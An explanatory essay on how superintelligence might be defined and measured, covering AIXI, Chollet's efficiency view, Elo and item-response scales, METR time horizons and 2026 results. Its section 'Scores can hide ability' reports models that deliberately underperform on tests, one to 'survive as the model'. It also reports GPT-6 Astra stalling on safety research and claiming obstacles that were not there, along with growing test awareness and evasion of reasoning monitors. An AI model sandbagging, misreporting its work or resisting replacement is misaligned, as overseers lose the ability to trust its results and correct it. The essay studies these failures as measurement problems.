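AIXI is a theoretical agent that achieves the maximum score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and initially gives simpler ones higher probabilities, using the same weights as the score. After each observation, it updates these probabilities, considers every possible future, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

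Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Proving that a program is the shortest that produces some output requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those may run for a very long time without revealing whether they will ever finish. Even if the complexities were known, considering every possible future would take far too much computation. The score has the same problem. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on estimating it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and noted that it is computable only asymptotically, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

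AIXI has the best weighted average across environments, but it is not the best agent in every one. For example, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, which starts out knowing nothing about Earth, while Google's system starts with a lot of relevant knowledge. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison with a trained model would first give AIXI the same training data.

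Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as the upper end of a continuum. AGI is somewhere along it, ASI (which they define as outperforming large groups of experts) is further up, and increasingly powerful ASIs could approach AIXI without reaching it. Researchers have already written algorithms that approximate AIXI more closely when given more computing power, but steady gains from the brute-force versions require very rapidly growing amounts of it. The score gives Genewein and colleagues a well-understood upper limit and a reason to treat intelligence as a matter of degree, but they don't use it literally. Nobody knows where humans are on this continuum, so it can't be used to work out how far ability could rise above human level.

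### Why a superintelligence would not be omnipotent

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limits that would apply to any ASI:

- Physics limits communication and computation. No signal travels faster than light, so a message from Earth takes at least three minutes to reach Mars. There are also limits on how little energy it takes to erase information, how fast a computer can run, and how much information fits in a finite space with finite energy.
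- Experiments take time if no simulation of them is accurate enough. Finding out whether a drug prevents dementia twenty years later may take twenty years.
- Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of matter may be physically impossible to make.
- Measurements are never perfectly precise and knowledge is never complete, which limits how well anyone can predict or control events.
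- Some problems may take more computing steps than any machine could carry out.
- Logic leaves some questions without an answer. For example, no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes uncertainty that more data of the same kind cannot reduce. In July 2025, 67.1% of households responded to the survey behind the official US unemployment figures. If 60% of those households answered yes to a question, the true share among all households could be anywhere from about 40% to 73%, depending on how the rest would have answered. Surveying ten times as many households at the same response rate would not narrow that range. To narrow it, a superintelligence would need another source of data or an assumption about the missing households, as a human statistician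 would.

These limits rule out omnipotence, but most leave a lot of room above human ability. Limits on computation often apply only to the worst case or to perfect solutions. A delivery company may be unable to find the shortest route through 10,000 addresses, but it can find a very good one. Some supposed limits are also unproven. Most computer scientists believe that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, but nobody has proved it. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their list does not settle whether an ASI could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

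### The score depends on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. If a machine has the rules of chess built in, a program that describes chess can be very short. Switching machines changes the complexity of every environment by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the machines. But a ten-bit change in complexity changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. In the example with three environments, suppose that describing chess takes 1 bit on another machine and describing the game in which one button gives a reward takes 4. The chess engine then scores 0.66 and the learner 0.28, so their order reverses.

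*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that the choice of reference machine can bring the score of any computable way of behaving close to the maximum, even that of doing nothing. In that case, the proof constructs an environment that seems normal as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. It then chooses a reference machine on which this environment has such a short description that the environment dominates the score. An AIXI designed for one machine can also score close to the minimum on another. The paper calls the score, which Hutter had helped invent, "entirely subjective".

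Prediction is less sensitive to the choice of machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when an ideal predictor forecasts a sequence, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. A predictor sees the right answer each time and can correct itself. But an agent that wrongly expects disaster from pressing a button may never press it, and so never learn that it is safe.

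One reply is that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter had already admitted that changing the machine could reorder agents, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent systems as long as the machine was simple. This is plausible, but it requires a definition of "simple". Leike and Hutter report that one attempt to identify natural machines failed because the probabilities it relied on do not exist. Another proposal is to require that a machine be easy to translate to and from a standard one, but this leaves open which machine should be the standard.

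The proofs show that nothing guarantees two systems will rank in the same order of intelligence under different reasonable machines, which matters most when the systems are close. They don't establish that the order would change for a frontier AI model and a thermostat. The upper end of Genewein and colleagues' continuum also depends on the choice of machine, because each machine has its own AIXI. Genewein and colleagues accept that this choice may matter in practice.

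Dominitz and Manski object to giving simpler environments more weight, since they know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. However, any weighting of infinitely many environments has to favour some over others, so anyone who rejects this one has to choose another.

### One number can hide a jagged profile

Agents with the same score can have completely different abilities. With the original weights in the example, an agent that earns 0.5 in the first environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.25, and so does one that earns the full reward in only the second environment. Someone who wants to know whether a system could design a dangerous virus would learn very little from its score.

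A single score is more informative about people than about machines, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. An essay on the blog Notes from the Circus accepts this pattern but argues that it does not show that everyone has some amount of a single thing called intelligence. It cites a 2006 model by Han van der Maas and colleagues, in which separate abilities help each other develop and so produce the same correlations without any common factor. Whatever explains the pattern in people, it need not hold for machines. Chess engines, for example, play chess better than any human but cannot do other kinds of mental tests.

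Legg and Hutter allow that an intelligence test might give a list of numbers instead of a single one. Genewein and colleagues expect real systems to have uneven abilities, even though the score of an ideal algorithm would rise smoothly with computing power. Defenders of a single score can therefore accept that abilities are uneven and use the score only as a summary, but it would not show which abilities are superhuman.

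### Chollet: intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks performance is the wrong way to measure intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much relevant experience it had, and how different the final test is from that experience. If two programs start with the same knowledge and one becomes a chess grandmaster after 1,000 games and the other after 50 million, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by his definition.

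Chollet's main reason is that developers can raise a program's skill by giving it more data. With unlimited training data, a program could master any video game by storing situations and responses, then copying the response from the most similar situation. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players of the video game Dota 2, but within days of the public being allowed to play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, would count even a gigantic look-up table as highly intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments, because they judge a system only by how well it works.

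Chollet also gives a formula for how hard it is to generalise from training to a test:

generalisation difficulty = H(test solution | training solution) ÷ H(test solution)

H is again the length of the shortest program, and the vertical bar means "given". The test solution is the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and the training solution is the shortest one that does perfectly in training. The difficulty is 0 if the training solution works on the test, and close to 1 if it barely helps. In one of Chollet's examples, a program learns that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but this fails on the test number, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stored both training numbers and copied the label of the nearest one would have succeeded.

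Chollet's definition also relies on the shortest program, so nobody can calculate it exactly, and it depends somewhat on the reference machine. He openly accepts that choosing the range of tasks and how much each one matters is also subjective. He rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale because human intelligence is itself specialised. People navigate well in two dimensions, for example, but are almost helpless in four. He compares this to physical fitness, since a very fit person can run, swim and climb but could not survive on Venus.

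Chollet still thinks machines could exceed human intelligence, either by learning more efficiently over the same range of tasks or by covering a wider range. The two are separate, so a system could be ahead in efficiency and behind in range.

The ARC-AGI tests put his idea into practice with puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expected the third version to allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently humans and AI learn. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each level is scored by dividing the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the AI took, then squaring the result. An AI that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. The maximum is 115%, which an AI reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. An AI that uses half as many actions as the baseline gets the same score, so the test shows little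 about how far above human level an AI is. Aguilera Briones also warns that such tests may measure skill at one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of intelligence. For superintelligence, both efficiency and skill matter. A slow learner that already outperformed every expert could transform the world, while an efficient learner would be better at handling problems its developers didn't expect.

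### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI research give up generality as its goal and aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks outside the human domain. Unlike an ASI, it does not need to be good at everything already. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills, and they do not want to use human intelligence as the benchmark, as Chollet does.

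Goldfeder and colleagues base their case in part on the claim that humans are not general either. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but he is bad at chess compared with a computer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims could be true, because the disagreement is mostly about whether "general" should describe what a brain could do in principle or what it can do in practice.

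They also argue that general systems are inefficient. Under the No Free Lunch theorem, no algorithm does better than any other when averaged equally over all possible problems. And if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. They conclude that separate AI systems should handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

These arguments work less well against the Legg–Hutter score. Legg and Hutter had already replied that the theorem does not apply because they do not weight all environments equally. Their weights also add up to a finite total, so a finite number of environments account for 99% of it, and a system could concentrate on those. Some tasks also help with others, as algebra helps with physics. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, but note that training on several tasks can also make a system worse at some of them.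 They are right that no real system could reach the top of the scale, but that does not make the scale useless, just as engineers can measure a spacecraft's speed even though it cannot reach the speed of light.

Goldfeder and colleagues do not define "utility" in their account of SAI, so it is unclear which tasks outside the human domain count. They also set no minimum learning speed, so a system that took 300 years to learn surgery could qualify. Learning speed can also be as uneven across tasks as performance. If one system learns a language in an hour and surgery in a year, and another does the reverse, ranking them still requires deciding which task matters more.

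### Ranking systems without a single quantity

Some comparisons don't require weights. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. In the example with three environments, neither the learner nor the chess engine dominates the other. An agent that earned 0.95, 0.9 and 1.0 would dominate both and outscore them on every reference machine.

Dominance is useless for ranking agents if it has to hold across all computable tasks, because Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other in this sense. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes a rival for acting differently. Even AIXI does not dominate an agent that does nothing. Dominance therefore only helps once someone has chosen which tasks matter, which is the kind of subjective choice that Chollet accepts.

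We can judge whether a system outperforms every human at every task on a list without measuring intelligence as a single quantity. Imas and colleagues define superintelligence in this way, requiring an AI to beat every mix of human abilities. Definitions that say "nearly all" allow exceptions, so people still have to judge whether those exceptions matter.

Dominance also leaves many systems unranked. If one superintelligence is better at physics and another at persuasion, they can't be ranked by intelligence until someone specifies what the comparison is for. Dominitz and Manski describe the same situation in decision theory, where researchers agree on discarding dominated options but have no single best way to choose among the rest.

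Ranking systems by intelligence doesn't show how much more intelligent one is than another. Notes from the Circus gives the example of the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which ones scratch which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, but diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. Saying that a future system will be "ten times as intelligent" as a person, or extending a straight line of rising intelligence past human level, assumes that equal steps represent equal amounts, which nobody has shown for intelligence. Forecasters can make better-supported claims about quantities that have real units, such as how long a system takes to find a software bug or how much it costs to run.

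## How can a system be tested when it outperforms everyone who could judge it?

Even when people agree on a list of tasks, it is difficult to test whether a system beats everyone at them. Ordinary tests don't have enough hard questions, human graders may not recognise an answer better than their own, and nobody can test all of humanity to find the best person at each task. Solving one of these problems often doesn't help with the others. For example, writing harder questions doesn't help a grader who can't follow the answers.

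### Tests run out of hard questions

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is too easy to separate the strongest performers. Suppose a good doctor answers 95 out of 100 exam questions correctly, and two AI systems answer 99 and 100. The scores don't show whether one system is far better than the other, or whether they are equally good and the one-mark difference comes from an error in the answer key.

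Some scales have a ceiling built in. Chojecki's, for example, converts each raw result r into a score:

score = (r − L) ÷ (U − L), with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1

On Chojecki's scale, L is the result of a strong existing system, and U is a target such as the performance of a team of experts. If L is 40 and U is 80, systems with raw results of 80 and 160 both score 1. A system that outperforms the experts therefore gets the same score as one that matches them.

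Test writers usually respond by writing harder questions, which works as long as they know the answers. When they don't, they need questions whose answers they can check even if they couldn't find them themselves.

### Graders may not recognise a better answer

Essays, business plans and research proposals have no answer key, so people have to grade them, and people can misjudge work that is better than their own. In the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, which was decided by fixed rules rather than expert opinion. An unusual plan for reforming a tax system can't be checked that quickly, and an economist who wrongly dismisses it may never discover the error.

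A similar problem arises when graders' opinions become the answer key. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than humans, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the correct score on such a test is whatever a panel of experts agreed on, a system with better judgment than the panel loses marks whenever it disagrees, and the system that best imitates the experts gets the top mark. Research on scalable oversight, which tries to let weaker supervisors judge stronger systems, is partly an attempt to avoid this problem.

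### Nobody can sample all of humanity

To show that a system outperforms all humans, a tester would need to know how good the best human is. Testers can only measure a sample, and the best person in a sample is usually far below the best person alive. If ability follows a normal curve, the expected gap is easy to calculate:

| Number of people | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
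|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 |

A system 4 standard deviations above the mean would probably beat everyone in a sample of 10,000 people, but about 250,000 people worldwide would still outperform it.

Real skills may not follow this curve. Most people have never tried to read an X-ray or write a compiler, so the relevant number is how many have trained, and those people are partly selected for talent. Some skills also have a limit. Nobody can score above 100% on addition, so the best people cluster just below that.

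Other skills are probably more spread out at the top than a normal curve allows. If talent, practice and good teaching multiply each other's effects, the logarithm of a person's output may follow the curve instead. If the natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of 100 people produces roughly 3.5 times as much as the median person, the best of 10,000 about 7 times, and the best of eight billion about 25 times. A tester who studied 10,000 people would have little reason to expect anyone that productive.

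In some fields, competition has already identified the best human. Chess players have competed internationally for well over a century, so a program that beats the world champion is very likely better than everyone. Most jobs have no world championship, so it is harder to find the best person to compare a system against.

### Head-to-head ratings

Competition also makes it possible to measure skill without a grader. Chess uses the Elo system, which gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference:

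expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400</sup>)

A world champion might be rated 2,850 and an engine 3,650, which is roughly today's gap. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as half, the champion's expected score per game is 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>2</sup>), or about 0.01. Over 101 games, that would be something like two draws and 99 losses.

Matches against people also have a ceiling effect. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant multiplied by the difference between the actual and expected results. If the constant is 10, the engine gains only 0.1 points for beating the champion. Another 400 points of strength would lower the champion's expected score to one point per 1,001 games, and no champion would play enough games for anyone to notice the difference.

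Testers can rate engines that far outperform humans by having the engines play each other. An engine with a 200-point advantage should score about 76%, which a tester can measure accurately in a few hundred games. Four such steps, each between two engines of similar strength, add up to 800 points, and only the weakest engine in the chain has to play a human. The scale can keep going up as long as each new engine has an opponent of comparable strength.

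Adding up the steps assumes that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that this assumption can fail badly. They trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go engine far stronger than any human. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though it wasn't good at Go in general. Human experts then learned to beat KataGo the same way, without a computer's help. A rating summarises results against the usual opponents, so it may not reflect a weakness that none of them tried to exploit.

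Ratings are also relative to the pool of players. If people and engines mostly play within their own groups, the two rating lists might not share a zero point, so the 800-point gap above is only approximate. Head-to-head ratings also need contests with a clear winner. Testers can ask people to choose the better of two essays and calculate ratings from their choices, but those ratings again depend on the graders' judgment.

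### Answers that are hard to find but easy to check

Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds. Many harder problems are also easier to check than to solve, so a person can check an answer without being able to find it.

Mathematical proofs are the best example. Someone writes the theorem in a formal language such as Lean, and a short, well-tested program checks that every step of the proof follows from the ones before it. This check doesn't depend on understanding why the proof works. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-generated Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much quantum computers can speed up calculations. The conjecture was an open problem, so no test writer could have supplied the answer.

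Genewein and colleagues also list an AI system that found and validated nearly a thousand Linux kernel flaws that could give an attacker extra privileges. A tester can similarly check such a flaw by running the attack and seeing whether it gains those privileges.

These checks have gaps. A Lean proof proves only the formal statement, which may differ subtly from the theorem people care about. A checked solution shows that a system can solve one problem but gives little evidence of how often it fails at others, so testers have to record failures too. Testers also can't use a list of open problems to rank two systems that both solve all of them or both solve none.

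Forecasts are also easy to check, but only after the event. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Luck makes small differences in skill hard to see. Suppose a set of unrelated events each have an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 80% every time while another says 70%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by only 0.01 per question on average, while the difference on individual questions has a standard deviation of 0.08. The better forecaster's lead would take about 256 questions to reach two standard errors. If a superintelligence were only slightly better than the best human forecasters because most of the remaining uncertainty was irreducible, showing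 its lead might take thousands of questions.

The abilities that testers can check above human level are also the easiest for developers to train. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use for choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes years to confirm. Many checked proofs are therefore strong evidence of a system's mathematical ability but much weaker evidence of its judgment.

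### Consistency checks

When nobody can check a system's answers, a tester may still be able to show that they contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). If a system puts the chance of a Mars landing at 30% by 2035 and at 20% by 2040, a tester needs no knowledge of rockets to see that at least one forecast is wrong, because any landing by 2035 is also a landing by 2040.

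Fluri and colleagues found contradictions in all three areas they tested. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted sports records that got better and then worse over time, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the testers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

Passing such checks proves little by itself. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question is useless, but their probabilities for an event happening and not happening always add up to 100%. Failing doesn't show that a system is below human level either, since the chess engine could still beat any person. The checks are good at finding particular mistakes in a superhuman system, but not at measuring how capable it is.

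### Putting many tests on one scale

Since each test has a limited range, another approach is to link easy tests to hard ones. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. In a common version:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

- θ is the ability of the person or system.
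- b is the difficulty of the question. When θ equals b, the chance is 50%.
- a is how sharply the question separates stronger performers from weaker ones.

This is very similar to the Elo formula, with a question in place of the opponent. It can also compare systems that have no useful test in common. Suppose an old model scores 20% on an easy test and a newer one scores 80%. On a harder test, the newer model scores 20% and the latest one 80%. If a is 1, each model is about 2.8 points of ability above the one before it, so the latest is about 5.5 points above the old one. Neither test alone measures this gap well, because the latest model would score about 98.5% on the easy test and the old one about 1.5% on the hard test.

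Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks in this way. Genewein and colleagues call the method "benchmark stitching" and consider it a sound way to extrapolate progress. Companies have started to calculate their own versions. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version shows progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

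A point on the index has no obvious meaning outside it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that the length of tasks a model can complete 80% of the time doubles with every five points. At 14 points a year, task length would grow about sevenfold each year, and at 16.4 points, nearly tenfold. But the rule comes from models that METR has already tested, and nobody knows whether it holds for stronger ones.

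The index also doesn't fully avoid ceiling effects. If a model gets every question right, the formula can't set an upper limit on its ability, because a higher value of θ always fits the results better. Linking old tests together helps only if the best model still gets some questions wrong on the hardest test. And unless the best humans take the same tests, no one can tell whether the leading model has passed them, even if it leads the index by a wide margin. Like the Legg–Hutter score, a single index also hides how uneven a model's abilities are.

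### How METR's time horizons depend on people

METR's best-known measure does have people on the scale. It expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can.
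2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR checks for cheating and technical faults.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

GPT-5, for instance, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The figure measures task difficulty, not how long the model worked, since agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete. GPT-5's success rate also varied among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

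Hours are more familiar than index points, but they don't measure difficulty uniformly. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

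### When tasks outgrow the human baseline

Models have now reached the limit of what this method can measure. METR (2026) reported in February that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took contractors eight hours or less. When it released an enlarged set, METR (2026) acknowledged that the set still had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

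Few hard tasks are left, so small changes have large effects on the results. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one more success raises the success rate in that range by 7 percentage points. Many of these tasks were cybersecurity contests and machine learning problems, which companies were already training their models to do. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of older models less.

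The human times are uncertain too. METR uses only successful attempts, so if one person finishes a task in four hours and two others give up after ten, it counts as a four-hour task. For some tasks it has no reliable human times and uses estimates instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, so the growth rate is much better established than the horizons themselves. However, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short and could distort the growth rate as well.

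Timing people on longer tasks is slow and expensive. Asking three people to do each of 30 month-long tasks would take seven and a half person-years. Timing someone on a year-long task would take a year. Newsroom America reports that the length of tasks models can complete had been doubling every four months, so that length might be eight times greater by the end of the year.

Even with unlimited money, METR could only time tasks that somebody finishes. Proving the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, for example, had no human completion time because no person had done it. Time horizons therefore measure AI progress on work that people can do, and are undefined for the tasks that would most clearly distinguish a superintelligence from a team of experts.

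### Where the measure stands in late 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 and warned that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that need judgment.

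In one of the new tasks, models designed an AI evaluation and METR's staff graded the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The staff could grade the designs with some confidence because they could design better evaluations themselves. If models become better at this than the staff, it will be harder to tell a brilliant evaluation from a strange one. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

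The results companies have published from real work are much lower. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% time horizon of only two or three hours on OpenAI's own work. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 and 41 times longer.

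Part of this gap arises because METR's contractors are new to each task, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Naam estimates that this makes the contractors up to ten times slower, which would leave a factor of about three at OpenAI to explain. Messy instructions and goals that no program can score probably account for much of the rest. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, so its figures don't measure performance on a fixed set of tasks. Benchmarks seem to overstate how much of a researcher's day an agent can take over, but low success rates on real work don't show that the benchmark results are wrong.

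### Scores can hide ability

A model may also score lower than it could. Some causes are mundane, such as a missing tool, a broken task or too little computing time. To catch these faults, METR tries different setups on a small set of practice tasks before the main test.

Tests can also fail because a model holds back on purpose. In 2025, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research studied "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. LLMBase describes one test in which a model reasoned that it had to score no more than 50% to "survive as the model", then answered only 4 of 10 questions correctly. Anyone who saw only the score would have thought the model was weak at the subject.

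OpenAI reported a less calculated form of underperformance in November 2026. According to *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, researchers noticed that when the company's GPT-6 Astra model worked on AI safety, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days, then went quickly once the researchers switched to another model.

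OpenAI tested whether its models perform differently on safety research than on research to improve AI capabilities. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, it used pairs of coding tasks in which the code was technically the same, but changed the names, comments and documentation to present one version as safety research and the other as capabilities research. It graded the work against a hidden list of items. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

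Astra's ethical doubts seem to contribute to the 6-point gap. The gap fell only to 5 points when OpenAI left out open refusals, and to 4.7 when it also left out cases where Astra explicitly decided in its written reasoning to hold back. It fell to 0.75 when OpenAI removed every case with even a brief ethical doubt. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically hiding its abilities, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, though it can't rule out motives that never appear in the written reasoning.

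For measurement, the motive matters less than how hard the gap was to see. In most of the sessions that first worried the researchers, OpenAI's monitors flagged no misbehaviour and the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. OpenAI could measure the gap only because it had a second version of each task to compare. A tester with only the safety version would have recorded 10% and had no reason to doubt it. An expert may notice when a system below human level fails at something easy, but when no human can do the task, a system that underperforms looks the same as one that finds the task too hard.

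Matched tasks can reveal such a gap if the system holds back on only one version, but not if it holds back equally on both, for instance because it recognises that both are tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which found that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. It was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

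Awareness of being tested can change what a model does. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes how researchers in the 2025 study edited models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed signs that the model knew it was being tested, and less common when they added such signs. The experiment measured honesty rather than ability, and a model that recognises a test might well try harder. GPT-6.2 Astra's greater awareness is therefore a reason to trust its scores less, but it does not show that they are too low. thezvi notes that its results on some biology tests fell slightly and worries that it may have held back, but ordinary noise or a change in training could also have caused the drop.

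## Has any system of 2026 reached the top level?

No current AI system outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The best ones are better than every mathematician at some kinds of mathematics, forecast about as well as professional forecasters, and design worse AI evaluations than METR's staff. People began arguing publicly about whether this amounts to superintelligence in November 2026, when Elon Musk responded to an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis by announcing that superintelligence had arrived, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" and replied that cars still can't drive themselves everywhere.

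Using the word "superintelligence" is weak evidence of what a speaker believes about AI's capabilities. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* reports that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" on their companies' third-quarter earnings calls, about a month after President Trump ordered federal agencies to do the same. The order presumably applies the term even to basic AI tools, such as an agency's spam filter.

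### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros are the complex numbers at which the function equals zero, and they determine how far the number of primes below any given point differs from a smooth estimate.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, more than anyone could read. The communities around Lean and its mathematics library certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. In *Verification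 files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that all 175,187 files compile and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Few people expected this so soon. In August, Anthropic had described an attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that any further one would be solved by the end of the year.

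Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, an ASI must outperform a whole research field working for ten years with the technology of 2010. For this one problem, the actual decade from 2010 to 2020 comes close to that baseline. Number theorists did not prove the hypothesis in that time, though most were working on other things and nobody was coordinating them.

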